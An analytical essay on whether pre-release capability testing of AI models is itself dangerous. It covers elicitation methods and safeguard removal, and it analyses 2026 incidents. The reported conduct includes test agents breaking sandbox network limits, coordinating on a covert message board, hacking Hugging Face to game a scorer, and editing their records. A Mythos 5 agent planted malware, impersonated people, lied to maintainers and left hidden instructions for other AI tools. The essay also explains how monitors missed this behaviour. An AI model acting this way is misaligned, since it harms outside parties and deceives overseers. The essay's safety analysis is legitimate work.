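
Suppose good containment leaves a 10% chance that a dangerous model causes an incident during the test, with an average severity of 50. The test then adds 20% × 10% × 50 = 1 unit. If containment is poor and the incident is more serious, with a 50% chance and a severity of 200, the test adds 20% × 50% × 200 = 20 units.

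| Choice | Harm from release | Harm from test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, ordinary safeguards | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Test with good containment | 5.6 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Test with poor containment | 5.6 | 20 | 25.6 |
| Test with good containment, result ignored | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| No test, stronger safeguards regardless | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The well-contained test cuts total harm by two thirds, and the poorly contained one makes matters worse. In general, testing lowers total harm in this example if

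chance of finding the ability × harm that stronger safeguards prevent > chance of a test incident × its severity

where every term refers to a dangerous model. The left side is 80% × 90 = 72. The right side is 5 with good containment and 100 with poor containment.

The 20% chance that the model is dangerous cancels out of this condition because it multiplies both sides. A more worrying model is more likely to cause harm both in the test and after release. Ignorance about the model is therefore a reason to improve containment, which lowers only the right side, but not in itself a reason to skip the test.

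A hurried test does worse. If testers had time to find the ability in only one dangerous model in twenty, the left side would fall to 4.5, and even the well-contained test would add to total harm. A shorter test might also cause fewer incidents, which would narrow the gap, but limiting testers to a few days can remove much of the benefit and still leave some of the danger.

The test must also be able to change the developer's decision. If the developer would release the model with ordinary safeguards whatever the result, the test prevents no harm and adds its own. If the developer would use stronger safeguards anyway, the test again prevents nothing, and a falsely reassuring result could lead the developer to drop those safeguards. In the table, stronger safeguards without a test produce the least harm. But they also block legitimate work, such as that of security researchers, so developers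 don't use them for every model. If we count that loss as 15 units whenever the safeguards are in place, the total is 17 units for using them without a test and 9 for the well-contained test.

Some test results, even inconclusive ones, have changed decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

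The evidence from Zero Energy is less clear. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. But OpenAI had already been strengthening its protections. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might have launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same way without AISI's result. The result could still be useful to others, and Constantin reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

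The reply is weaker for models the developer doesn't intend to release. OpenAI built the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in only for internal use, so skipping its test would not have left the public to discover what it could do. OpenAI's staff would probably have found out while using it for their work.

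## Testers push the model as far as it will go

The argument's second premise is that elicitation can make a model under test more dangerous than the version the public gets. The increase in danger varies widely. In 2025, OpenAI trained one of its models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and the result was still mostly weaker than a model the company already sold. The July 2026 hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face is at the other extreme.

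### From better tools to extra training

Testers connect a model to its tools through a program called a scaffold, such as the one ARC built for GPT-4. In a hacking test, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it inside the sandbox, and the model reads the output before writing its next command.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that browsing helped a model with biology but hardly at all with hacking. On hacking challenges, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

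Testers also let the model reason for longer. They set reasoning effort to its highest level and raise the agent's token limit, so that it can start again when an approach fails.

Another method is to repeat the task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably alert its owner. Repetition doesn't always help. When the team had many copies of the model answer the same biology questions and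 took the most popular answers, scores did not improve.

The most drastic method is further training. Testers can reward the model for answering requests it would normally refuse, or train it on tasks like those in the test. Unlike better tools or longer runs, further training produces a new set of weights, which someone has to guard even after the test ends.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

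In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI cannot monitor these users or take the model back, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. Testing only the release version would therefore have understated the danger. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did what they thought a capable attacker might do. They imagined someone who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

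The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the release version scored about zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the estimated score of human experts. But the fine-tuned version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three.

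The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version failed on every practice network unless it received hints. The failures mostly came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points.

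OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The group's conclusion contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI had also asked outsiders to look for weaknesses in the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, including plotting scores against computing power, to show whether a model would improve further with more of it, and reporting refusals separately from real failures. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, and METR judged that OpenAI had carried out all four urgent recommendations on elicitation.

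METR was less satisfied with how OpenAI decided what counts as "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had pushed the model more easily than its conclusion. The study probably didn't find the model's limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that restoring the hazardous material they had filtered out of pretraining might have raised the scores further.

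This is the clearest case of a test that creates the hazard it measures. For the study, OpenAI made a new version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and trained it on tasks related to biological threats. OpenAI kept the weights private and published only an outline of the method, but a thief or a careless insider could have leaked the weights. The hazard turned out to be modest because the model was fairly weak, but OpenAI could not be sure of that until the training was over.

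The study added little long-term danger, because once gpt-oss was public, anyone with enough skill, data and money could repeat the training. The same kind of test would add more risk with a closed model, because outsiders can't freely retrain one unless they steal its weights, and a version its developer has trained to be dangerous may be the only such model that exists.

### ExploitGym and the models OpenAI tested

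By 2026, OpenAI had models that did not give up easily, and it tested them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues introduced in May (*ExploitGym*, 2026). The benchmark measures whether an agent can take a known flaw in a program, which may only make the program crash, and turn it into a working attack. The agent receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must gain enough control over the program to read a hidden flag.

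The 898 tasks come from real flaws in widely used software, including 185 in a browser component and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped with some of the experiments. An attempt succeeds only if the agent retrieves the flag and a second AI agent confirms from the record that the first used the intended flaw. In the original experiments, agents had two hours per task and most of the models' safeguards were off. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15.

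OpenAI pushed much harder in July, when it launched tens of thousands of agents, let many of them run for days, and gave some far more reasoning than its products allow. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on a research model of similar size, which only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, as well as other abilities. Both models had reduced safeguards against hacking, though neither was a helpful-only model.

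The agents had no direct internet access and, in most cases, were not supposed to communicate. But they could install software through a shared package service, a program inside OpenAI's network that fetches software from the internet and stores copies.

### From the first messages to the public disclosure

The agents had been misusing the package service for weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's staff noticed several times.

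| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note on the package service, asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the service | |
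| 27 June | Agents probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the service crash | Staff found the break-in, closed the route they knew of and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents found new ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages | |
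| 10 July | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 17 July | | The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
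| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The 27 June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, which began two weeks later. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. They had most of the important facts but let the run continue.

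After the crash in July, staff treated the break-in mainly as a security flaw to repair. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or didn't see its significance, although another team had come across it in May. OpenAI now says some of these signals should have led it to respond sooner. The repair fixed one flaw, but agents with the same tasks, tools and budgets soon found others.

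The message board that agents used to coordinate the attack began late on 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents also began to organise themselves. About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same impossible task but a much larger budget received the first agent's notes and began to assign work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that stemmed from this agent's assignments. Agents with little budget left were recruited by others for experiments that could ruin their own attempts, as long as the group learned something. But agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait.

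On 9 July, agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base for the attack. On 11 July, they combined the exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. About 700 agents took part. They obtained some private data and credentials for other services, including the company's internal messaging.

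The attack slowed partly by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The danger outlasted the runs that caused it. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model in a separate evaluation found material that earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator access there.

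### Why impossible tasks and long runs mattered

According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. They included these programs unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw allows an attack. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

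The 22% may be lower than the authors' estimate because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could have "solved" an impossible task by getting the flag some other way.

An agent may stop once it solves its task, but if the task is impossible, it either gives up or carries on until its budget runs out. OpenAI had trained the research model to carry on. Once the legitimate approaches had failed, the ones left to try were increasingly likely to be outside the rules. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that an external attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

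Agents with more reasoning effort were also more likely to use the board. Longer reasoning may make a model more willing to break rules, but longer runs also give an agent more time to come across the board and then receive requests from others. Testers who want to know the most a model can do need long runs, so they face the higher risk either way.

Removing the impossible tasks would help, but is hard to do without weakening the test. Before any model has solved a task, testers often can't tell whether it is impossible or just beyond current models. If they dropped every unsolved task, they would lose the ones most likely to reveal a new ability. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which might reduce the problem without making the test easier.

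Testers ran many agents at once to get many independent attempts, but the agents worked together through the message board. This made the test more dangerous and also spoiled the measurement, because if an agent succeeds with help from hundreds of others, its score doesn't measure what one agent can do alone.

The agents could have scored well without attacking anyone. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second model to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had left that check out, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

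### What the agents were looking for

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain answers. However, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how to make a calculated flag look genuine.

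Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
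| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60 as targeting the scorer and about 30 as targeting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate, so their conclusion is reasonable but not firm. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, although it also mentions efforts to fool the scorer.

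Both accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither found evidence of a wider plan. Some agents altered parts of their own records, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One wrote that the others were "clearly unethical" and that it would not join. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

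The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders, within limits that OpenAI set. They spent six days on its premises over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and estimated that these covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

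The volume of material was probably a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. The investigators caught several of the model's errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule that out. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives because they depend less on the model's judgement.

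### A warning shot, or an agent that did as it was asked

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says it showed that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, argued that the agent had found a way to cheat, not gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American. By contrast, *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a misaligned AI going rogue, even though it was in some sense only doing what it was told.

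Woodward is right that the agents' goals stayed close to the test. They were told to attack software, and almost all of the 100 agents in the sample were looking for information about the scorer. But "it did it" is hard to square with their instructions, which told them to use one particular flaw in one particular program and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help others, which nobody had asked them to do. A few declined to join, so the instructions did not make the attack unavoidable.

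Woodward's more relaxed reading gives more support to the claim that testing is especially risky. If the agents were mostly following instructions, the test's hacking tasks, impossible problems and enormous budgets produced the attack, and a model doing ordinary work would have had little reason to do anything similar. If the attack reflects a general tendency to cheat when stuck, the same model might do harm wherever it has a long, difficult job and access to tools, and testing only revealed the tendency early.

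The evidence suggests that the attack came partly from an existing tendency and partly from the test conditions. The message board first appeared during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking, so the tendency did not depend on a test of maximum ability. But it grew into an attack by hundreds of agents on another company only in the July evaluation, which was also the only setting that combined it with tens of thousands of agents, runs lasting days and impossible hacking tasks.

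### Millions of users against one test team

A test team may push a model hard for a few weeks, but a popular model's users can push it for years and will make far more attempts. Suppose a model shows a dangerous ability in only one of every 100,000 attempts. The ability would have about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a test with 10,000 independent runs, but it would appear about 100 times in ten million attempts by users. On this view, elicitation is a reason to worry more about release than about testing.

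The usual reply is that users do all this with safeguards on. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged much of the dangerous activity in the July incident. Users also rarely have testers' means. Most can't pay to run thousands of agents for days, and they can't use more reasoning than the product allows or freely retrain a closed model.

Their attempts are also more scattered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on the same benchmark at the same time, shared a package service and had a common interest in fooling the scorer. A million customers' agents have different tasks and usually run in separate environments. They could still leave messages for each other on public websites, as AISI's agents did on GitHub, but they would have less reason to cooperate.

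So users probably explore a wider range of behaviour, which is better for finding a rare failure or an unexpected trick. Testers push each attempt further, and their long, well-funded runs are better at producing an attack that takes many steps, such as the one on Hugging Face. For a closed model, the premise therefore holds best for harms that require sustained effort, and less well for harms that a single lucky answer could cause. It also depends on how well the safeguards work, because some of the millions of people trying to get past them will succeed.

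The reply fails for open-weight models. Someone who downloads gpt-oss can remove its refusals, train it further and run it for as long as they can pay for the computers. Wallace and colleagues had limited time to find the worst the model could do, whereas its users have no deadline and can add better scaffolds and training data as others develop them. For a model like this, most of the elicitation may happen after release, when the developer can't stop it.

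## Safeguards are switched off

Testers disable safeguards because they can't learn from a blocked attempt whether the model could have succeeded. This applies mainly to refusals and classifiers, which stop the behaviour that testers want to measure. Monitoring and network limits mostly matter when the model does something outside the task, so testers can often leave them on.

### What each layer does to the measurement

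If a model refuses a task, its score reflects its willingness rather than its ability, as when gpt-oss scored about zero on questions it always refused. Testers then need a version that complies, but refusal training changes the model's weights, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out that such a version may not exist. Developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, and they then have to make a helpful-only model specially for the test. Testers need one only if the ordinary model refuses, though, and the models in Anthropic's incidents attacked their targets with their safety training intact. Removing refusals could also remove useful restraint. A few of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face because they considered it unethical, and a model trained to comply with everything might have joined.

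Classifiers have to stop blocking before a hacking test can run. When Anthropic fed the records of its incidents to the classifiers of three released models, all of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. But a classifier scores text before blocking it, and only the blocking distorts the measurement. Testers could leave the scoring on and have a person review the highest-scoring text, although most of the alerts would concern the assigned attack.

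Products also come with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer. The system prompt for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, according to the company's technical report. Testers have some reason to leave out a general instruction to be careful, because it might lower a model's score on a hacking test. But an instruction about which machines the model may attack shouldn't make it worse at attacking them. Such rules take almost no effort to add, though a model may ignore them, as OpenAI's agents did.

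A monitor that only observes shouldn't affect performance unless the model notices it and behaves differently. One that can stop a run might cut off legitimate attempts, so frequent false alarms would lower the scores somewhat. Before July, OpenAI monitored chains of thought in many of its large reinforcement learning runs and in most of its internal coding work. It did not monitor them in the evaluations that led to the break-in, though it could have measured hacking ability with monitoring on.

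Network limits are a harder case because real attackers use the internet, and a model without it may fail because it lacks a tool. Testers can meet much of this need by installing tools beforehand or allowing access only to certain sites. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to use the network only to install software packages, and a stronger barrier that still allowed this would not have made the test less accurate.

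| Layer | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Kept in part | Kept | Kept |
| Classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Instructions | Short general prompt plus the task's rules | No statement of which systems were in scope | Scope stated, but no rules for using the internet |
| Live monitoring | No chain-of-thought monitoring | Usual monitoring off | General security monitoring only |
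| Network limits | In place, but agents broke through | Intended, but misconfigured | Internet open on purpose |

All three organisations had a good reason to remove the classifiers, but none had to go without monitoring designed for the test. Only AISI chose to leave the network open.

### The case for testing without safeguards

The 2025 paper argues that companies should test and report on models both before and after adding safeguards, which it calls mitigations, even though a developer could avoid the problem by testing only the version that customers will use. Testing without safeguards estimates what somebody could do with unrestricted access. People can get close to such access by finding a prompt that defeats the safeguards (a jailbreak), retraining the model through the developer's fine-tuning service, or stealing the weights. Testing with safeguards gives only a lower-bound estimate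 of the harm someone could do through the product, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

The two results together support decisions that neither could support alone:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
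| Dangerous ability found | May be safe as a restricted product, but not with open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrated this with four models of the time. They first asked the models questions about chemistry that could be useful for weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, while each of the others complied with fewer than 15%. o1 would therefore have seemed about as dangerous as GPT-4o in a test of knowledge alone, and about as dangerous as Gemini, which knew much less, in a test of refusals alone.

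The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger the safeguards. Testers can therefore sometimes measure a dangerous ability with every safeguard on. Hacking would be difficult to test this way, because the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, and a working classifier would block it.

The paper's argument justifies removing fewer safeguards than testers removed in 2026. The paper defines a model without mitigations as one that never refuses a request, so testers have to remove whatever makes it refuse, but they can still monitor it and keep it off the internet. Bowen and colleagues also recommended giving government institutes access to models without safeguards, under strict security. By July 2026, AISI could switch off the developers' hacking classifiers, but its security had not kept up with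 the models.

### AISI's test of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI did 122 runs on seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI disabled the developers' hacking classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations.

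The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It did not explain how they could use the internet.

Of the 19 out-of-scope actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code. It then researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve the change. It sent messages and files, some of them harmful, directly to real people. It also left hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding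 tools to find and follow them.

A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it inside an isolated environment. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent briefly gained access to that environment and that someone publicly warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and had a second false account post a supportive review, timed to look independent. It edited its earlier activity to make it seem harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. But a maintainer had recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

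GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It opened accounts with outside services and used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server in its test environment to the internet, with attack code intended for the practice network. This didn't work, and OpenAI knows of no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. The agent was still trying to get into the practice network, but AISI counted the actions as out of scope because the task didn't require them and they involved real accounts and services.

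AISI discovered all this on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

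The detection was partly lucky. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without those restrictions, it might have worked over an ordinary connection for longer without anyone at AISI noticing.

AISI found that the actions caused no harm, though some had limited real effects. It attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence on a hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible. AISI had granted internet access without anticipating that agents would use it against real people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. It had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend, needed such instructions.

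AISI published the prompt, and the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded from it that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules. A reader's comment on his post, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" from the prompt. Schneier's interpretation fits the lack of any rule about the internet, but it fits less well with the list of permitted networks. A person given the same prompt would also hardly have taken it as permission to deceive strangers.

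Adding the missing rules to AISI's prompt probably wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that, in later simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

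### Replaying the incidents with safeguards on

OpenAI and Anthropic both checked afterwards whether their usual safeguards would have stopped their models. OpenAI used a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, general prompts it uses for testing research models with the system prompt and scaffold from its products. According to the technical report, the product prompt and scaffold "can" reduce the rate a hundredfold, so the reduction may be smaller in other set-ups.

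The reduction came from changes to the instructions and the program around the model, which are easy to make in a test. If these changes also made the model worse at the permitted attack, the safer test would measure its ability less fully. If they did not, testers could have avoided most of the danger and lost almost none of the measurement.

OpenAI also tried its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks certain actions before they happen, on recorded runs. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI found that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

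This last result is weaker than it sounds. For its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour in the incident. If the replayed system included those improvements, the replay overstates what monitoring would have caught in July. Even if there had been an alert in July, staff might have let the run continue, as they did after the real alert on 27 June.

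Anthropic replayed its three main incidents through several safeguards: the hacking classifiers on its released models, an offline monitor that reads the records afterwards, and auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code that checks proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones.

| Model in the incident | Turns each classifier flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have flagged it? |
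|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | over 40% | 66% | Probably not; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | over 40% | 55% | Yes; it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | over 40% | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but only by blocking the test itself, since they triggered on the instructions. Anthropic therefore also had them score the models' actions alone, which produced the figures in the table. A single flag ends a session. If each turn independently had a 40% chance of a flag, a model would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through ten turns (0.6 to the power of 10), so an ordinary customer would have found it very hard to repeat these attacks. But a monitor in a hacking test has to distinguish an attack on a practice machine from an attack on a real company.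 The replay doesn't show that the classifiers can do this, because they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet.

Auto mode comes closer to that job, but its results were less consistent. After three blocks in a row, it asks the user whether to go ahead. If blocks were independent, three consecutive actions would all be blocked about 29% of the time for Mythos 5, but only about once in 2,900 times for the research model. These figures are rough because real blocks probably cluster, but they suggest that auto mode would soon have alerted a user to Mythos 5 and might never have done so for the research model. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag task, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

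The offline monitor failed with Mythos 5 for a different reason. The model had written in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from 1% to about 50%.

Replaying a recorded run can show whether a safeguard recognises harmful behaviour, but not what the model would have done after being blocked, because the recording continues unchanged. Anthropic partly addressed this by restarting the models from the point where auto mode blocked them. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic did not run enough of these experiments to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually get through.

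Replays of known incidents also can't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, because the companies already knew something had gone wrong in those runs. In a large test, if a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have to sort through 200 false alarms along with any real ones, and they might start to ignore the alerts.

### Is the danger in the configuration or the stage?

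If the usual safeguards would have prevented most of this, the danger may come from their absence rather than from pre-release testing itself. If so, a model without them would be just as dangerous after release, and a properly protected test would be fairly safe. The release status of the models involved helps to test this objection.

| Model | Incident | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's test | Released, with safeguards |
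| Mythos 5 | AISI's test | Available by invitation; its sibling Fable 5 was public, with classifiers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face break-in | Released in July, possibly before the attack |
| OpenAI's research model | Hugging Face break-in | Never intended for release |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's fourth incident | Unreleased checkpoint |
| Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's incidents | In tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release |
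| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic's incidents | No planned general release |

"Pre-release testing" is the wrong name for the best-documented of these incidents, because neither model that strayed in AISI's test was waiting for a release decision. AISI says neither model was commercially available in the configuration it tested.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol supports the objection. The model had already been released, yet it strayed when AISI ran it with an open connection and no classifiers. This happened in only one run, so it is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is stronger evidence because the task stayed the same and only the configuration changed.

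On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during a test. The site's address happened to match the fictional target's name, and a misconfiguration had again left the test environment connected to the internet. Models from two developers had now gone wrong in Irregular's environments, so the set-up is a more likely common cause than a peculiarity of one company's models.

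But the configuration can't explain everything. Anthropic also ran simulations of ordinary software work, such as data engineering, in which the model could finish the task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in real work. The simulations still show that a model can cross boundaries without being told to attack anything, and that models in the same set-up can behave very differently.

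Stage and configuration are also hard to separate in practice. Few people besides testers have a good reason to run a highly capable model without refusals or classifiers, so this configuration will tend to appear in testing. The link to testing is much weaker for other safeguards, such as monitoring and network limits, which some tests lack because of habit, error or cost. A developer can restore these and still learn nearly as much about the model.

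The same configuration can also occur outside testing. According to the technical report, OpenAI's training runs, like its evaluations, often lack production safeguards, and its agents' first message board appeared during training. Invited users of Mythos 5, who already work without Fable 5's classifiers, could recreate much of AISI's test by adding an open connection and a difficult hacking task.

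## The model is told that nothing is real

In a hacking test, testers instruct a model to attack and often add that the targets are simulated or that there is no internet connection. If this is true, a model that would refuse to attack a real company can attack a fictional one without doing anything wrong, but if it is false, the same behaviour harms somebody. According to the argument's fourth premise, such a prompt can remove a reason for restraint that applies in ordinary use.

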